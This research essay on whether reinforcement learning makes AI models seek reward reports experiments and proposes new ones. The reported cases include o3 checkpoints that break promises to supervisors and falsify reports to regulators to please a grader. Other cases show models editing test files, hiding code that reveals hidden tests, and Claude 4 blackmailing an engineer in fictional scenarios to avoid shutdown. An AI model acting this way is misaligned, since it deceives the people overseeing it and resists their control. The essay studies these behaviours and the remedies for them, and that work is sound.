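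The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity. For each square, the classifiers could predict which direction the agent would next step onto it from, and which direction it would next push a box off it. Together these predictions formed a map of the agent's planned route, and the map became more accurate with further rounds of computation. The network seemed to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, and to drop routes that wouldn't work. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, the agent often took it, so this activity was guiding the agent's behaviour.

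Reward training can therefore produce a planner without anyone designing one. The agent's plans end with boxes on marked squares, which is an event in the game. The agent also has to look beyond the next reward, because pushing a box onto the nearest marked square can block the others. But solving the puzzle, getting the boxes into place and earning the most reward all require the same pushes, so the plans don't show which of these is the agent's goal. The researchers also trained the classifiers to detect this kind of plan and didn't test for a representation of reward.

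### Learning the proxies before learning to plan

The agent in the Sokoban experiment plans, but its proxy doesn't conflict with the objective. The two do conflict in the keys and chests experiment, where the agent hasn't been shown to plan. Neither experiment reproduces the order in Yudkowsky's argument, where an animal has its rewards before it can plan. Korb and Brumley's simulation varied the order in which tastes and prediction evolved, but its agents only chose between two actions.

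A combined experiment could start with easy mazes that have few keys and many chests, so that agents can do well by going to the nearest key. Once the agents reliably seek keys, the researchers would add boxes that must be pushed aside in the right order, while keeping keys scarce. They would use Bush and colleagues' methods to check that planning had developed. Then they would give the agents more keys than chests and put a surplus key behind an unfamiliar box puzzle. A second group of agents would learn to solve box puzzles before encountering any keys.

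If new planners adopt existing proxies, the agents that learned about keys first should plan elaborate routes to keys they can't use, and the agents that learned to plan first should do this less. If the order makes no difference, the inheritance argument is much weaker for artificial agents, regardless of what happened in evolution. Researchers could then add training mazes in which hoarding keys reduces reward, and count how many each group needs before it stops hoarding. This would test whether varied training corrects a planner's goal or comes too late.

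The experiment could also test for reward-seeking if a coloured light in every maze showed which object currently earned reward. Suppose the light usually indicated chests but sometimes gems, and the agent learned both signals. If a new combination of signals then made keys worthless and gems valuable, an agent that planned for reward would go straight to the gems, while one that had come to value keys would collect keys first. The researchers would still need to confirm that the agent understood the new combination, because an agent that misread the light would behave like one that didn't care about it.

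## What language models pursue after reinforcement learning

Unlike an agent in a maze, a language model can form beliefs about what its grader rewards from ordinary text, even if the text is false. Researchers can therefore change those beliefs and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in July 2026 with checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Their experiments are the most direct test so far of what a planner pursues after training by reward.

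### What the answers leave open

A grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model's answers rarely show whether it is following the grader or the developers' intent. An exception was a test in which the user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

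Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of these cases. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints that Apollo Research examined wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

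Researchers could state the grader's preferences in the prompt, but capable models often suspect a test. When a prompt said that the grader and the users preferred different coding styles, GPT-5.5 treated this as a test and wrote in the users' preferred style. In another transcript, a model appeared loyal to the users but sided with them because it thought graders would reward that.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

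To change a model's beliefs without making it suspicious, the researchers trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages written as if some claim were true. Earlier work had found that beliefs taught this way survive hostile questioning and affect how a model handles related tasks. The documents described what the grader rewarded but didn't show AI models acting on it, because the model might have copied that behavior.

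Teaching a model one belief about its grader isn't enough to show what the model is pursuing. Suppose it reads that its grader prefers Python list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, to longer for-loops. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and started using them.

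They therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy read that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted for-loops, and the other read the reverse. Højmark and colleagues measure the difference between the copies:

gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(users want comprehensions, grader wants loops)

Each rate is the share of answers that use comprehensions. A model that favors comprehensions for their own sake uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is zero. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the users' preference. The researchers repeated the test with two other coding-style choices, and with OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law in place of users.

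To check the method, Apollo Research trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Apollo Research attributes this to training that was too weak to overcome the same leaning in the original model. Any single gap could also reflect how convincing the documents were. A change in the gap between two versions of the same model is better evidence, since both versions read the same documents.

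### A promise to a supervisor

In the most revealing test, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a programming task. To get access, it has to promise its supervisor never to use the tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had read the reverse. The four candidate targets predict different behaviour:

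| What the model pursues | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| What its developers want | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
| The usual rewarding event, a finished program | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Whatever the grader rewards | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |
| Honesty, as a learned value | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |

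The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Suppose each attempt followed one row of the table. Let D, E, G and H be the shares of attempts that followed the developers, the rewarding event, the grader and honesty. For the late checkpoint,

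E + G = 87% and D + E = 9%

For the late checkpoint, E can't exceed 9%, so G is at least 78%. For the early checkpoint, the same reasoning puts G between 16% and 40% and H at 36% or more. On this simple model, following the grader explains most of the late checkpoint's behaviour but less than half of the early one's.

The documents probably did more than change beliefs about the grader. Before training on them, the early checkpoint broke its promise much more often than either copy did afterwards. Apollo Research suspects that training on so many documents about honesty made both copies more honest. If so, H overstates how much the early checkpoint valued honesty. The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before this training, and its behaviour changed only when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

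The researchers found the same pattern when a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The two copies differed only slightly for the early checkpoint but greatly for the late one.

They also tested coding style at four checkpoints, using 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between the other three stayed small. The increase was clear on short programs and in the promise scenario, but uncertain on some of the other tasks.

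The increase might have occurred because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents. The small gaps between other parties don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and EU law would show no gap however well it had absorbed the documents. The researchers separately examined this explanation and the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents. They concluded that neither could explain the increase.

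### What following the grader could mean

The promise experiment is strong evidence against three of the four targets being the late checkpoint's main goal in that setting. It doesn't establish exactly what the checkpoint was trying to get from the grader. The checkpoint may have been seeking approval or any of the goals that Redwood Research distinguishes, such as high reward or deployment, or protecting some other goal from retraining. A model with any of these aims would have broken the promise in one copy and kept it in the other.

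The model also had no way to raise its score without doing what it predicted the grader would approve of. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval from one that pursues the reward number and would tamper with it. Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer is about the second kind of model.

The experiment also does not show how the goal formed. If o3 often thought about its grader just before earning a reward, it could have come to value pleasing the grader through the process Turner describes.

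A more innocent explanation is that a model might treat what the grader rewards as better evidence of OpenAI's wishes than anything its leaders say, because OpenAI builds the grader. Employees similarly learn what a company values by watching who gets promoted. Such a model would be pursuing the original objective with a mistaken idea of what it was. This explanation fits the promise experiment better than the results on coding style, where the model also came to favor the grader more over users. And in one transcript, the late checkpoint cited the leadership's view that broken commitments are failures even when the task gets done, then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and broke its promise. The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

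The checkpoints came from a single training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave. The researchers chose mostly short programming tasks and included some because they expected ambiguous situations to prompt reasoning about grading. Models' behavior might depend less on graders in ordinary conversation.

An attempt to replicate the result on another model found no effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project from December 2026, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The training may not have made Olmo a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its behaviour enough to tell. Apollo Research had revised its own documents many times before they worked reliably, and warned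 that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way. Still, there is no sign yet that all reinforcement learning on such tasks produces the trend seen in o3.

Comparing checkpoints shows that a trait has become more common but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in training make a trait spread. Applying it to o3 and Olmo might explain why they differ.

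### Models that learn to cheat

Cheating on a test is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than it seems. METR, which evaluates AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal a task's hidden tests. A model aiming only to pass the tests would have the same reason to do this as one aiming for a high score.

Good behaviour can be just as ambiguous. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could write the expected test answers into its program but decides against it because the grader would probably notice. The model behaves as intended, but only to get reward. A simple game-playing agent that moves in circles to collect points is cheating, but it isn't seeking reward, because it has no concept of a grader.

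Apollo Research tested whether learning to cheat makes a model favour its grader more. It used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, both of which had learned to pass by editing the test files. The table gives the average gap in favour of the grader when the models chose between comprehensions and for-loops in short programs.

| Model | Before learning to cheat | After learning to cheat |
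|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The result for gpt-oss-120b is hard to explain if training taught it only to pass tests. Comprehensions don't help a program pass, and the invented documents never mentioned editing test files. The model seems to have learned, more generally, to pursue whatever the grader rewards. Turner's view that models that hack their tests are aiming to pass them would therefore understate what such training can do.

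Kimi learned to cheat in the same way but became only slightly more responsive to the grader's coding preferences. Redwood Research had already noticed that the training affected Kimi less. The documents also described OpenAI's grader, and Kimi, which comes from another company, had less reason to treat that grader as its own. In any case, a model can learn to cheat without becoming much more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

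In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used invented documents to teach a model that reward models have certain biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that it had only read about. Its behaviour can't have been just a set of rewarded habits, because it combined a goal with new knowledge, as a planner does. But the researchers set out to build a model with that goal, so the study shows how such a goal generalizes, not how often ordinary training produces one. The study also can't distinguish pursuing a high score from trying to please whatever is judging the answer.

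MacDiarmid and colleagues found in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) that rewarding models for unintended behaviour could also make them misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. Apollo Research suggests that such models learn to distinguish between getting the grader's approval and doing the task properly.

Reward-seeking may be how the problem starts, but it doesn't by itself explain misbehaviour that earns no reward. The spread of misbehaviour fits the fourth candidate better. A model that practises cheating may acquire values, or an idea of what kind of AI it is, that affect its behaviour elsewhere. But it could also misbehave because it wrongly expects a reward, and the spread alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

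One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, gives some support to the explanation based on values. During training, developers tell the model to cheat, so that it is following instructions when it does. The model still cheats and earns the reward. Bad behaviour can still spread, but it spreads less. Turner's account predicts something like this reduction, since the model's reasoning was about following instructions when it earned the reward.

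### Teaching the intended goal

Anthropic has had some success teaching models to behave as it wants. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to prevent this.

In one scenario, the model's goal was to serve American interests, and it reasoned that it couldn't do so once it was shut down. A retargetable planner would behave this way if it took its goal from the prompt and nothing else restrained it. Kutasov and colleagues think rewards in training had not encouraged blackmail. Most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools it could act with. They believe that in unfamiliar situations the model drew on text about AIs in its training data, much of it science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 did behave worse in one scenario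 when the AI had a name other than Claude.

Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of text are given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
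| A similar amount, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens with reasons | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Correct examples helped only a little without good reasons. The advice conversations worked best for their size, although in them the user faced the dilemma and the AI took no action. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why.

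Models trained on the advice also behaved better on a broader set of tests than models trained on the larger collections of similar dilemmas. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

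These results count against the idea that the models had only learned to refuse in particular situations, because training on advice to users changed how a model acted when it faced a dilemma itself. They are good evidence that training can move behaviour towards the original objective. The model may now pursue Anthropic's objectives, or it may have learned values such as honesty that happen to lead to the same choices. In the second case, those values came largely from examples and stories, which theories of reward learning tend to leave out.

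A model that sought reward and had learned what Anthropic's graders like could also have passed these tests. To check for this, researchers could give two copies of the newly trained model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, as in the promise experiment. If the model cared about honesty, both copies would keep their promise.

Kutasov and colleagues partly based their approach on the hidden-objective study. In that study, training a model to exploit some biases had led it to exploit others. They hoped that if a model first read about Claude's whole character, training it on part of that character would likewise lead it to show the rest. The same method might therefore teach a model to follow a constitution or to flatter its grader, depending on what it reads and which behaviour its developers then train.

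The later reinforcement learning in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The experiment didn't show whether the model would retain what it learned from the documents if a grader rewarded cheating. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to reduce the risk that a model learns to cheat in such training.

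OpenAI has had less success with documents. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early experiments in which a model was trained on documents about misaligned AI between its basic training and its training in reasoning. This made the model behave worse in situations like those the documents described, but the effect tended to disappear after the training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains their different results.

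Reinforcement learning can also reward good character directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios, and found broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated the main results with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The model improved on subjects outside its training and became harder to corrupt with prompts that told it to play a harmful character. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because the training examples weren't good enough for them or they had less room to improve. But because the grader rewarded the traits the developers wanted, these gains can't show whether a model values truthfulness or has only learned that truthfulness is rewarded.

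### How far the lessons reach

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey, also at Anthropic, judged that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not a measurement, but it fits what happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is also compatible with the success of the advice to users, because the most obvious training data had worked much less well.

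Reward-seeking is one possible cause. A model that is honest in one kind of test only to earn reward may not be honest where it expects a different grader or none. Apollo Research cites preliminary evidence from Schoen and colleagues (2025), who trained models not to scheme and found that the training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

A model could also learn real values that are active only in familiar situations, as shard theory would predict. It might care about honesty in conversation but not recognize that honesty also applies when it edits a file. More varied training should help this model, though not a reward-seeker, by connecting the value to new situations.
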